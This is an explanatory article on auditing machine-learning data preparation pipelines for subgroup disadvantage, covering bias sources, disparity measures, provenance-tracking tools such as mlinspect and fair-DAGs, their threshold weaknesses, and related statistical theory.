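# Auditing data preparation for subgroup disadvantage before a model is trained

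## What an early fairness audit examines

A predictive model is a program that uses patterns in past cases to estimate an unknown outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or a patient will fall seriously ill. Banks, hospitals and employers use these models to help decide who gets a loan, extra care or an interview, but the models often work worse for some groups of people than for others. In an early fairness audit, auditors look for causes of these differences in the training data, and in the steps that produced the data, before anyone trains the final model. They compare subgroups, which are groups of people who share a characteristic such as sex, race or age, or a combination of these.

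### From raw records to a trained model

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) treat data collection as the first stage in the life of a model. Someone picks a population, decides which facts about each person to measure (the features), and picks the outcome the model should predict (the label). The data then goes through a preparation pipeline, which is a sequence of operations. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) sorts the common operations into seven kinds: removing rows, removing columns, adding rows, adding columns, changing values, joining two tables, and appending one table to another. Engineers then fit a model to one part of the resulting table, the training data, and measure its errors on another part, the test data, before they put it to use.

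Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2021), in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, work through an invented but ordinary example. A data scientist wants to predict which patients face serious complications, and has a legal obligation to make the model work equally well across ages and races. The script does the following:

1. It joins a table of patient demographics to a table of clinical histories by social security number.
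2. It computes the mean number of complications in each age group, and labels a patient positive if the patient's own count is more than 1.2 times that mean.
3. It keeps seven columns and discards the rest, including the age group.
4. It keeps only patients from certain counties.
5. It fills gaps in the columns for smoking, county and race with the commonest value in each column (filling gaps is called imputation), and turns everything into numbers. Last names become vectors from a ready-made word embedding, a table that maps words to lists of numbers.
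6. It splits the rows into training and test data and trains a neural network.

Grafberger and colleagues mark six places where this ordinary data science script can cause problems, all before the neural network. Some are easy to miss. For example, the embedding may have no vector for rare non-Western names, which may make the model less accurate for people with those names.

### How a subgroup loses out

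The simplest disadvantage is having too few records from a subgroup. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite work showing that a classifier built on ImageNet was worse at recognising categories such as "bridegroom" in images from Pakistan or India than in images from North America and Western Europe. Even in a perfectly representative sample, a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the records, which may be too few to learn from.

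Records can also be present but missing many values. *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) describes a survey of parents in which 6–7% more values were missing for students from under-represented minorities than for White and Asian students. On questions about a secondary caregiver, the difference was 15%, because more of these students live with a single parent. The missing values therefore carry information. An engineer who fills them with a typical value records a second caregiver for some of these children who don't have one.

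A wrong label can do harm even when every record is complete. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care. Its makers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict health care costs. Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the algorithm ranked them as less needy than they were. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions.

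Features may carry less information about some people than others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that a widely used US credit score predicted later default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), which captures how reliably a score ranks people who go on to default as riskier than people who do not. Fitting a separate model to each group or giving groups different weights barely narrowed the gap. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans or a short history, explained roughly half of it. Measuring instruments can also cause the problem. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that pulse oximeters have produced racially biased readings of blood oxygen because of differences in skin characteristics.

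Finally, preparation can remove people from the data. In a hypothetical table of 800 patients from one subgroup and 200 from another, suppose 95% of the larger subgroup but only 70% of the smaller one have a matching clinical history. The join in the hospital script would keep 760 patients from the larger subgroup and 140 from the smaller, and the smaller subgroup's share would fall from 20% to under 16% without any warning. A filter by county has the same effect if the counties differ in age or race. So does the common practice of deleting every row with a missing value, if one subgroup has more of them. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) points out that the model may then be more accurate for the other subgroup.

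The right remedy depends on which of these causes the disadvantage. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. A colleague whose model rates women as less suitable for a job also collects more data on women, but sees no change. His labels are ratings by human assessors, and more ratings of the same kind reproduce the same prejudice.

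### Measuring a disparity

A disparity is a difference between subgroups in a model's decisions or errors. The usual measures all come from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by what the model predicted and what was true. Take "positive" to mean the favourable outcome, such as the loan or the place in the care programme. True positives (TP) are people whom the model rightly marks positive, and false positives (FP) are people whom it wrongly marks positive. False negatives (FN) are positive cases that it misses, and true negatives (TN) are the rest. With one such table for each subgroup:

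- The demographic parity difference is the difference between subgroups in (TP + FP) / everyone, the share of people who get the favourable prediction.
- The equal opportunity difference is the difference in TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly positive cases that the model recognises.
- Predictive parity holds when TP / (TP + FP), the share of favourable predictions that turn out right, is equal across subgroups. This share is also known as precision.

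An invented example shows how much these can differ. In this example, the base rate is the share of a subgroup's records with the favourable label.

| | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 |
| False positives | 10 | 4 |
| True negatives | 40 | 76 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share with favourable prediction | 50% | 20% |
| Share of positive cases recognised | 80% | 80% |
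| Precision | 80% | 80% |

This model has an equal opportunity difference of zero and satisfies predictive parity, and its demographic parity difference is 30 percentage points. That is no quirk of the numbers. For any subgroup,

share with favourable prediction = base rate × share of positive cases recognised ÷ precision.

If base rates differ, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, for any model that gets some positive cases right. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of conflict a critical challenge in deploying these systems, since base rates differ in most real settings.

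An auditor can compute base rates from the labels before a model exists, and a large difference between subgroups means the team will have to choose which fairness measure to prioritize. But the calculation assumes the labels are correct. If Obermeyer and colleagues had computed base rates of "high need" from costs, those rates would have understated the needs of Black patients, as would any equal opportunity difference based on the same labels.

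### Describing, auditing and repairing

People use "auditing the data" for three activities that are better kept apart.

Describing the data means recording each subgroup's size, labels, and number of missing values or errors at a single point in the pipeline. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues began with such a description in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, examining whether being flagged by common error detectors was associated with sex, race and age in five research datasets. A description can reveal a shortage of one subgroup, but not whether the shortage was already in the raw records or arose during data preparation.

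Auditing a preparation step requires two measurements, one before the step and one after it. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) does this for a filter in DataComp, a project for building large training sets of images and captions. It compares pass rates, the percentage of each demographic group's raw data that gets through the filter. Since the filter is the only step between the two measurements, it accounts for any difference in pass rates. The reason for that effect is harder to establish, because data about one group may come from websites with better image descriptions. The researchers also had to infer who belonged to which group.

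Repairing means changing the data, or the step, in response. FairPrep, the benchmarking framework in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), takes a dataset and a repair method, and computes fairness measures on the original and the repaired data. It then trains a model on each version and compares their predictions, because a repair can improve the fairness measures on the data without reducing the model's disparities. Deck and colleagues divide repairs into refining the data at hand (relabelling, reweighting, removing rows) and extending them with new people, features or labels. Of the 41 primary studies in their review, 35 refined the data and only six extended them, even though some problems in the previous section, especially the thin credit files, come from information that nobody has collected.

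### What an early audit can find, and what it cannot

The hospital script splits off its test data near the end, after the join and the county filter. Patients removed by those steps are in neither the training data nor the test data, so a tester learns nothing about them from the model's errors, however finely those are broken down by subgroup. The age column is also gone by then, so the tester cannot compute error rates by age without returning to earlier tables. A patient with no recorded race may be counted in the majority group, because imputation filled the missing value with the most common one. Catching these problems requires inspecting the intermediate tables, either by hand or with a tool that traces rows through the pipeline. Many existing methods for finding subgroups on which a model fails do not help because, as Schelter notes in *Reconstructing and Querying ML Pipeline Intermediates*,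 they assume a single, static input dataset.

Label problems can also survive a test of the finished model. The care algorithm looked fine when judged on costs, since at the median risk score Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An early audit can miss such problems too, because checking a label requires a second measure of what it stands for, such as the diagnoses and laboratory results that Obermeyer and colleagues had. If several candidate labels are available, a small sample may be enough. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) returned to this case with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and measured how hard each subgroup's records are to learn. Among high-risk patients, Black and White patients differed on that measure when risk was defined by cost, but did not differ detectably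 when it was defined by chronic conditions. This is encouraging, though the researchers were looking for a well-known bias in a dataset that already contained the better label.

A test of the finished model can find disparities that an early audit can't. Equal opportunity and predictive parity are properties of predictions, so measuring them requires a model. A small trial model can stand in, but the final one may behave differently. Choices made during training can also create disparities even when the data is unobjectionable. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) lists the type of model, the loss function (the formula for error that training minimises) and the learning rule among these choices.

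In *Towards Integrating Fairness Transparently in Industrial Applications*, Dodwell, Flynn and colleagues (2020) describe an example in which a model fails a fairness test that its training data passed. An imaginary company wants to offer discounts to likely early adopters of a service. It measures fairness by disparate impact, the ratio form of demographic parity, which divides one subgroup's rate of favourable outcomes by the other's. The company accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. The data pass checks for sparse subgroups and for features that could stand in for sex, race or marital status. The ratio for sex in the labels is 0.84, which also passes, but a logistic regression trained on the data produces predictions with a ratio of 0.79, which fails. The example shows that passing an early audit doesn't guarantee that the model will pass, but the outcomes are simulated and the drop is small,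 so it offers little evidence of how often this happens or how bad it gets.

### Who is in the data, and for whom the task is harder

Most of the checks so far belong to a fairness audit of the data, which examines who is present and with what labels. A complexity audit examines whether favourable and unfavourable cases are harder to tell apart in one subgroup than in another. This difference, called a complexity gap, can exist even when two subgroups have equal numbers and equal base rates. Suresh and Guttag give the example of diabetes, where levels of HbA1c, the standard blood marker, differ in complex ways across ethnicities and sexes. A single model of complications may therefore suit no group well, even if every group is equally represented.

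Under Gulamali and colleagues' scheme, a subgroup whose only problem is too few records needs balanced sampling, while one whose records are more varied and harder to learn needs new data collected from that subgroup alone. An auditor who only counts people would recommend balanced sampling in both cases.

Even correctly diagnosing a problem in the data may not lead to a better model. Black and colleagues cite experiments in which enlarging the dataset or bringing groups' base rates closer together did not always reduce disparities in selection or error rates. Studies of early audits therefore need to test both whether the audits' findings predict disparities in the finished model and whether acting on those findings reduces them.

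## Tools that track groups through data preparation

An auditor can count by hand the members of each subgroup before and after a single filter. Doing this for a whole script is tedious, and the column that marks the subgroup may be gone by the later steps. Two open-source Python libraries, fair-DAGs (2020) and mlinspect (2021), automate the counting; some of the same researchers worked on both. Each library runs an ordinary preparation script and produces a diagram of its steps with subgroup counts.

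### Reading a script as a graph

The diagram is a directed acyclic graph. Each node is an operation, each arrow carries data from one operation to the next, and no path leads back to its starting point. Database systems plan queries similarly. This helps an audit because many differently written scripts reduce to a few types of operation. In pandas, the standard Python library for tables, `merge` is a join, and `dropna`, which deletes rows with missing values, is a filter. Scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, supplies imputers, which fill in missing values, and encoders, which turn categories into numbers.

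Of these operations, only joins, filters and imputers can change a subgroup's share. Rescaling incomes or dropping a column leaves everyone in place.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Instrumentation of Preprocessing Pipelines for Machine Learning*, built the fair-DAGs library on this idea. The user supplies the script and names the column to predict and the columns that mark protected groups. The library parses the code, recognises the pandas and scikit-learn calls, and inserts code that records group counts and label rates around the risky operations. It can't handle loops or branches. The researchers point out that more than 87% of the cells in data science notebooks contain neither. The share of whole notebooks without them must be lower, because a notebook has many cells and a single loop is enough to cause trouble.

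The version of mlinspect in *Data distribution debugging in machine learning pipelines* (2022) avoids this limit. When the script starts, mlinspect replaces pandas and scikit-learn functions with wrappers that call the original function and record its inputs and outputs. The graph therefore shows the operations that ran, whichever branch the script took. However, someone has to write a wrapper for each function, and mlinspect covers only a selection of them.

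### Following people after their column is gone

The hospital script from the previous section drops its age column just before the filter by county, so nobody can check the filter's effect by counting ages afterwards. mlinspect solves this with provenance, a record of which input rows produced which output rows. As Grafberger and colleagues describe it, the mechanism works roughly like this:

1. When the script loads the patient file, mlinspect stores each patient's age group and race as a note attached to the row, outside the table itself.
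2. If an operation keeps every row in the same order, as scaling does, mlinspect copies the notes straight to the output rows.
3. If an operation can drop or reorder rows, mlinspect first adds a hidden column of row identifiers. It lets the operation run, uses the surviving identifiers to match notes to output rows, and deletes the hidden column before the script continues.
4. After each operation it counts the notes, which gives every subgroup's share even if the table no longer has an age column.
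5. A check called NoBiasIntroducedFor compares the shares before and after each operation.

The comparison uses the relative change,

(share after − share before) / share before,

and mlinspect warns the user if this falls below −0.3, a threshold that users can change. Take six people, three of them aged 20 and three aged 60, and a filter that keeps one of the younger people and two of the older ones. The younger group's share falls from one half to one third. The relative change is −0.33, so mlinspect issues a warning and highlights the filter in the graph.

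Two further checks cover other problems in the hospital script. One searches the model's feature names for forbidden ones such as "race", and the other counts patients' names for which the word embedding has no vector. Because the first check looks only at feature names, it would miss a postcode column that closely correlates with race.

When an operation combines many rows into one, such as computing a mean per age group, mlinspect loses track of the original rows and treats the result as a new data source. This does no harm in the hospital script, which joins the means back onto individual patients, but it would matter if the training data had one row per household or clinic. Schüle, Scalerandi and colleagues, in *Blue Elephants Inspecting Pandas*, rebuilt mlinspect's checks in the database language SQL and kept the link to the original rows. Each combined row carries a list of the original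 rows' identifiers, which a query can unpack to look up the missing column in the original table.

### What the tools found in example pipelines

Yang and colleagues tried fair-DAGs on two standard research datasets. One, Adult income, covers about 33,000 people from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The first pipeline, which earlier fairness studies had used, deletes every row with a missing value. This removed 1,647 people, or 7.2% of the data, including 6% of the high-earning women and 3.9% of the high-earning men. (The paper describes this as twice as many, but the ratio is about 1.5.) The differences were larger for combined subgroups. The step removed 17.1% of low-income women in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, compared with 8.9% of low-income White women.

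The other dataset, COMPAS, covers 6,889 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with risk scores from a commercial tool. The pipeline applied the filters that the news organisation ProPublica had used in its investigation of the scores. Among defendants with high scores, the filter on the time between arrest and screening removed 18.5% of the men and 16.7% of the women, which Yang and colleagues judged to be fairly even. An auditor who gets a result like this can move on to other steps.

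Yang and colleagues report that the under-representation of women in Adult income after the deletions came with a higher false positive rate in the trained model. This doesn't establish that deleting rows caused the errors, because the women's error rate might have been just as high with all the rows in place. The natural comparison is a model trained on data with the gaps filled in. The researchers built that pipeline as their second example but give no error rates for it.

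The evidence for mlinspect comes mostly from problems that its developers planted. In *mlinspect*, Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the hospital script on data in which county correlates with race, so the county filter shifts the racial balance. The tool marks the filter in the graph, and users can click on it, read the responsible line of code, add another county to the list and rerun the check. In a separate study, six people with experience in data science or related fields each found two planted faults in a recidivism pipeline and one in a healthcare pipeline within half an hour. They thought the job would have taken longer without mlinspect, but nobody tried it that way, and the developers had recruited them from their own professional networks.

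These tools can find a shift in subgroup shares and trace it to a line of code. None of the demonstrations tested whether the shift made a model worse for people in those subgroups, or whether undoing it helped them.

Tracking also slows data preparation. Grafberger and colleagues timed four operations on 1,000 to 1 million rows and found that the overhead grew in proportion to the number of rows. They expected it to be large in absolute terms, because pandas runs fast compiled code while mlinspect's inspections run in ordinary Python. A later experimental version, which wasn't part of the public release, cut the overhead about tenfold. With that version, operations on a million rows took between 1.08 and 4.3 times as long as they did without tracking. The slowdown may not matter much in practice, since training a neural network often takes far longer than preparing its data.

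### A loss that the threshold lets through

A tool that warns only when a loss exceeds a threshold can miss a serious loss. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. The favourable label, "repaid", applies to 400 people in A and 60 in B. The lender's script deletes rows with missing income, which removes 40 people from A, 20 of them with favourable labels, and 60 people from B, 30 of them with favourable labels.

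B's share falls from 20% (200 of 1,000) to 15.6% (140 of 900). The relative change is −22%, so mlinspect gives no warning, even though the script has deleted 30% of B and only 5% of A. It has also deleted half of the B applicants who repaid their loans.

If a step keeps a fraction *k* of a subgroup and a fraction *K* of everyone, the subgroup's relative change is *k*/*K* − 1, which in this example is 0.70/0.90 − 1 = −0.22. The check is lenient because, with a threshold of −0.3, it warns only when the subgroup's survival rate falls below 70% of the overall rate. If A's losses stayed the same, B would have to lose 77 of its 200 members before mlinspect issued a warning.

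The check can also miss a large loss spread over several steps, because it evaluates each operation separately. Three steps in a row could each cut B's share by 22%, taking it from 20% to 9.5%, without triggering a warning. One participant in the mlinspect study noticed this problem. An auditor can catch such losses by also comparing the first table with the last.

An absolute threshold has a different weakness, because it can miss the loss of an entire small subgroup. Schüle and colleagues subtract one share from the other and give 25 percentage points as an example of an unacceptable change. By that rule, a subgroup that makes up 20% of the data could disappear without being flagged, because its share can fall by at most 20 points. The relative measure is better suited to minorities. For the lender, however, it is most informative to compare the removal rates themselves, 30% and 5%. mlinspect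 has a separate check for these rates, intended for filters that remove only a small part of the data but mainly from one group.

### Measures on a finished table

Many auditors have only the final training table. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool for checking data and models, offers several measures for this situation. The AWS documentation uses *a* for the favoured group and *d* for the disfavoured one, with *n*ₐ and *n*_d for the number of labels in each. If *q* is a group's base rate, the two most common measures are:

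- class imbalance = (*n*ₐ − *n*_d) / (*n*ₐ + *n*_d), which is 0 for groups of equal size and approaches 1 as the disfavoured group disappears
- difference in proportions of labels = *q*ₐ − *q*_d, which is 0 if the base rates are equal

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit from IBM, computes the label difference with the opposite sign, under the name statistical parity difference. It also computes the ratio *q*_d / *q*ₐ, which is the disparate impact measure from the previous section applied to labels. For the 1,000 applicants, these come to:

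| | Before deleting rows | After deleting rows |
|---|---|---|
| B's share | 20% | 15.6% |
| Class imbalance | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Base rate in A | 50% | 50% |
| Base rate in B | 30% | 21.4% |
| Difference in proportions of labels | 20 points | 28.6 points |
| Disparate impact | 0.60 | 0.43 |

With two groups, class imbalance is 1 minus twice the smaller group's share, so it adds no information beyond the share mlinspect has already checked. The label measures do detect the damage. Because of a decision about missing incomes, a model trained on the second table would underestimate how often B applicants repay.

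An auditor could get the same result from mlinspect by counting combinations of subgroup and label. B applicants with favourable labels fall from 60 in 1,000 to 30 in 900, a relative change of −44%, well past the threshold.

An auditor who saw only the second column could not tell that the script had created 8.6 of the 28.6 points. The gap might also reflect another factor, such as B applicants asking for larger loans. Clarify has a measure for this called conditional demographic disparity. Within each band of loan size, it subtracts the disfavoured group's share of the favourable labels from its share of the unfavourable ones. It then averages the results, weighting each band by the number of people in it. If the disparity nearly vanishes within bands, loan size accounts for most of it, but someone still has to decide whether loan size is a fair basis for the difference.

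General business software now includes similar measures. Qlik's *Detecting bias in machine learning models*, for example, describes a representation rate that compares the amount of data in each group with the total.

### Combined subgroups and coverage

Everything so far treats A and B as single groups, but the Adult income results show that the largest losses can fall on groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as sex and race. Tabulating every combination soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 full combinations, and 59,049 subgroups if each characteristic can also be left unspecified.

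*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2019) presents a method for finding subgroups that have too few rows in a dataset. It describes each subgroup by a pattern, such as "group B, woman, any age". A pattern's coverage is the number of rows that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if that number is below a threshold the analyst chooses. The method searches for maximal uncovered patterns, which are uncovered patterns that become covered if the analyst drops any one of their conditions.

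Suppose 24 of the lender's 140 remaining B applicants are women, the data include 300 women, and the threshold is 30. "Group B" and "woman" are both covered, but "group B, woman" has only 24 rows, so it is a maximal uncovered pattern. The auditor doesn't need to check "group B, woman, under 40", since it can't match more than 24 rows. Skipping narrower patterns like this saves most of the counting and gives the auditor a short list of broad gaps instead of hundreds of narrow ones. Asudeh and colleagues then look for the smallest set of additional records that would fill the gaps.

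Coverage usually describes a single table, but an auditor can combine it with provenance. Grafberger and colleagues suggest carrying the marks for the groups of interest through the whole pipeline and comparing its input with its final output. The auditor could then tell which women of group B the lender never recorded and which the script deleted.

### Small subgroups and false alarms

A covered subgroup can still be too small for a reliable estimate. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* people is

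1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a subgroup of 30 with a base rate of 50%, the margin of error is 18 points in either direction. For the 140 applicants left in B, with a base rate of 21.4%, it is about 7 points, so the data are compatible with a base rate of roughly 15% to 28% among similar applicants in general. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 720 people.

These margins apply when an auditor wants to generalise beyond the table. The auditor can confirm by counting that the script deleted 60 people from B, but needs statistics to judge whether the same step would treat future applicants the same way.

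To judge whether chance explains the change in B's base rate, the right comparison is between the people the step removed and the people it kept. The step removed 30 of the 60 B applicants with favourable labels (50%) and 30 of the 140 with unfavourable ones (21%). The margin on that difference of 29 points is about 14, so chance is a poor explanation. An easy mistake is to compare B's base rate before the step (30% of 200) with its base rate after (21.4% of 140) as if the two were independent samples, when the 140 people are among the 200. The difference of 8.6 points would then fall within its margin of 9.3.

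Checking more subgroups raises the chance of false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level and no data preparation step has any real effect, about five subgroups will still look significant. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but the audit will then miss more real effects in small groups.

A fixed threshold such as mlinspect's gives no protection against false warnings about small subgroups, because it ignores sample size. If a step deletes a fifth of a large table completely at random, a subgroup of ten people has about a 3% chance of losing five or more members, which is enough to trigger a warning. Among 200 such subgroups, an auditor would expect six or seven false warnings from this one step. For a subgroup of 100 people, a false warning would be extremely unlikely.

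Collecting enough data to audit every protected subgroup quickly becomes harder as the number of protected characteristics grows. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), which describes a Python toolkit for detecting bias, considers an auditor who compares the training data with the general population for each subgroup. The number of samples needed can grow in proportion to the number of subgroups, which is exponential in the number of protected characteristics. In practice, an auditor has to choose in advance which combinations of characteristics matter most.

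### Rerunning the pipeline

Subgroup shares and label gaps don't measure how a preparation step affects a lender's loans. One way to find out is to change the step, retrain the model and compare the results. The library mlwhatif (Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, 2023) automates this, using the same kind of graph as mlinspect. The user selects the filters and encoders to test. For each one, mlwhatif runs a copy of the pipeline with that operation removed or replaced by a standard alternative, and reports how accuracy or a fairness score changes. It merges the copies into a joint plan so that shared steps need to run only once.

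This comes much closer to measuring harm than counting rows does, but the result depends on the alternative chosen. If the lender's script no longer deletes rows with missing incomes, some models cannot run until the gaps are filled. The comparison is then between deleting rows and guessing the missing incomes, and a bad guess could make deletion look better than it is. The mlwhatif demonstration explains how to obtain such results but reports no fairness scores. Those have to come from controlled experiments on row removal.

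ArgusEyes, from the same team, is for routine screening. Developers can add it to the automatic tests that run whenever someone changes the code. *Automated Provenance-Based Screening of ML Data Preparation Pipelines* (Schelter, Guha and Grafberger, 2024) describes using record-level provenance to look for common mistakes, such as test records leaking into the training data, and to compute fairness measures for each group. Leakage matters to an audit because it makes a model's measured errors smaller than they will be in use.

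All of these tools require users to know what they are looking for. Grafberger, Groth and Schelter (2024) argue in *Towards Interactively Improving ML Data Preparation Code via "Shadow Pipelines"* that data scientists usually don't, and that they often discover serious problems only after deployment. They propose running hidden variants of a pipeline in the background while a programmer writes it. Each variant would search for one kind of problem, trace it to particular rows or operations, try a fix and suggest it to the programmer with an estimate of the benefit. The variants could also search for problems that span several operations, which would address a limitation of mlinspect, since it checks one operation at a time.

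The first experiments tested whether this could be fast enough. On 1,000 synthetic social media posts, reusing earlier results made the variants 4.7 to 38 times faster than rerunning everything, and after a small code change they updated in under a second in all but one case. But the researchers wrote the optimisations by hand for these particular pipelines. The three variants looked for groups of posts on which the model did badly, sensitivity to typing errors, and wrong labels. None tracked the shares of protected groups, and the researchers had not yet run a user study. Later that year, Grafberger (2024) listed mlinspect and mlwhatif as finished work and interactive suggestions as the remaining part of a doctoral project in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*.

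### The tools in 2026

mlinspect itself looks dormant. Ecosyste.ms, a service that monitors open-source projects, recorded the last change to its code in February 2024, as of a check in September 2025. The project had received no new issues or proposed changes in the preceding year, and it still required pandas 1.2.3 and scikit-learn 0.23.2, versions from around 2020 and 2021. A team with a current script would probably have to adapt either the script or the tool before running an audit.

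The underlying idea has fared better than the software and continues in a newer system, presented in *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*. The system records the history of individual rows in compact arrays, so developers can query that history while they are still writing the pipeline. The paper evaluates the system on three real pipelines and a synthetic benchmark. The system is for general exploration and debugging, so an auditor would have to add the subgroup comparisons.

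Hand-written wrappers become a burden when a script mixes several libraries. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) proposes a system, XProv, for such scripts. In one short example, pandas removes incomplete rows, the database engine DuckDB selects people over 30, and scikit-learn rescales the columns. XProv tracks rows across all three. It can also identify operations such as rescaling, in which each output value depends on other people's rows as well as the person's own.

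Language models are starting to write data preparation code. *SemPiper* (2026) demonstrates pipelines in which a user describes an operation in ordinary language and a model generates the code. Users can inspect the generated code, the intermediate data and the final model's performance, while an optimiser tries other versions of each operation. Each version of a filter may remove different people, so an auditor would need to repeat the subgroup counts for each one.

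## What theory says training data can reveal

A table can pass every count of people and labels and still produce a model that works much worse for one group. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and half of each group repaid. The only feature is whether an applicant had a steady job. It matches the label (steady job and repaid, or no steady job and defaulted) 90% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B, among payers and defaulters alike. A model that approves everyone with a steady job gives these results:

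| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, approved | 450 | 300 |
| Repaid, refused | 50 | 200 |
| Defaulted, approved | 50 | 200 |
| Defaulted, refused | 450 | 300 |
| Share approved | 50% | 50% |
| Share of positive cases recognised | 90% | 60% |

The groups have equal sizes, base rates and approval rates, but the equal opportunity difference is 30 percentage points. No other model using this feature would be more accurate, since a steady job makes repayment more likely in both groups. Class imbalance and the difference in label rates are both zero, so an auditor who relied on them would miss the problem. Measuring the complexity gap would reveal it, because payers and defaulters are harder to tell apart in group B.

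Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Their model had very different error rates for Hispanic and Black patients, although the death rates were close, at 10.3% and 10.9%. Group size didn't explain the differences in error either. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate of the five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%.

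Several theoretical results go further than counting. Most of them assume that the labels are correct, so they would not have exposed the problem with using cost as the label in the care algorithm.

### Guessing the group from the features

A lender who deletes the group column may still treat the groups differently if the other features reveal who belongs to which. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this observation into a test. The auditor trains a classifier to guess each person's group from the remaining features, and computes its balanced error rate:

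(share of A mistaken for B + share of B mistaken for A) / 2.

The score averages the shares of each group's members that are assigned to the wrong group, so a guesser can't score well by assigning everyone to the larger group. A perfect guesser scores 0 and a coin toss scores 1/2.

The link to lending comes from running the argument backwards. Suppose a model approves a share *s* of group A and a smaller share *β* of group B. Anyone could use its decisions to guess the group, by calling approved applicants A and refused applicants B. This guesser is wrong about 1 − *s* of A and *β* of B, so its balanced error rate is

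1/2 − (*s* − *β*)/2.

Under the 80% rule, a US guideline for spotting disparate impact, B's approval rate should be more than 0.8 times A's. If a model approves a share *s* of A and *β* of B and breaks the rule, *s* − *β* is at least *β*/4, so guessing people's group from the model's decisions has a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − *β*/8. If the best possible guesser using the model's features has a higher error rate than that, no model that uses these features and approves a share *β* of B can break the rule. When *β* is 40%, the guesser's error rate would have to be above 45%.

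This guarantee holds for any type of model and any outcome, but it covers only approval rates. In the lender's table, half of each group has a steady job, so nobody can guess an applicant's group better than chance. The data rightly pass the test, but the model still rejects 40% of B's good borrowers.

The guarantee also weakens as approvals become rarer. If the model approves 4% of B, the threshold is 49.5%, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a real sample. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that, in the extreme case where the classifier can reject everyone, a balanced error rate of 1/2 is compatible with any level of disparate impact. More realistically, a model that approves 1% of A and nobody in B has a balanced error rate of 49.5%. Before training, an auditor can only estimate *β* from the labels, and the guarantee does not cover a lender who later becomes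 much stricter.

The theorem also refers to the best possible guesser, but the auditor has only the one they trained. A simple classifier may fail to predict group membership from features when a stronger one would succeed. Feldman and colleagues tried the test on firefighters' promotion exams, German credit records and the Adult income data, including versions altered to hide the group. With three types of classifier, the only violations among datasets that passed were very close to the threshold.

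Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. A failure means some model could produce disparate impact with these features, but the lender's model may not. For example, height predicts sex fairly well, but a lending model might give it no weight.

### Noise, bias and variance

For differences in errors, Chen and colleagues imagine drawing many training sets from the same population and fitting the same type of model to each. They then split each group's average error into three parts:

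error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that the best possible predictor would still make with the available features. Bias is the loss from the typical model's departures from that best predictor, where "typical" means the majority vote of all the trained models. Variance comes from individual models departing from the majority vote because of the particular records they happened to get. (For yes-or-no predictions, the formula counts variance as negative wherever the majority vote differs from the best prediction, since a stray model may then stumble on the better answer.)

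Subtracting one group's error from the other's gives

difference in error = |(*N*ₐ − *N*ᵦ) + (*B*ₐ − *B*ᵦ) + (*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ)|,

where *N*, *B* and *V* are noise, bias and variance, and the subscripts mark the two groups.

The split matters because each part has its own remedy. Suppose repayment rises steadily with income in A, but in B it peaks at middle incomes. A straight-line model will fit A and misfit B however many records the lender collects, so the lender needs a more flexible model. If the model is flexible enough but has seen only 50 people from B, its predictions for B will vary widely from one training set to the next, and more records from B will reduce that variation. If people in B with identical features often have different outcomes, neither remedy is enough, and the lender has to measure new features.

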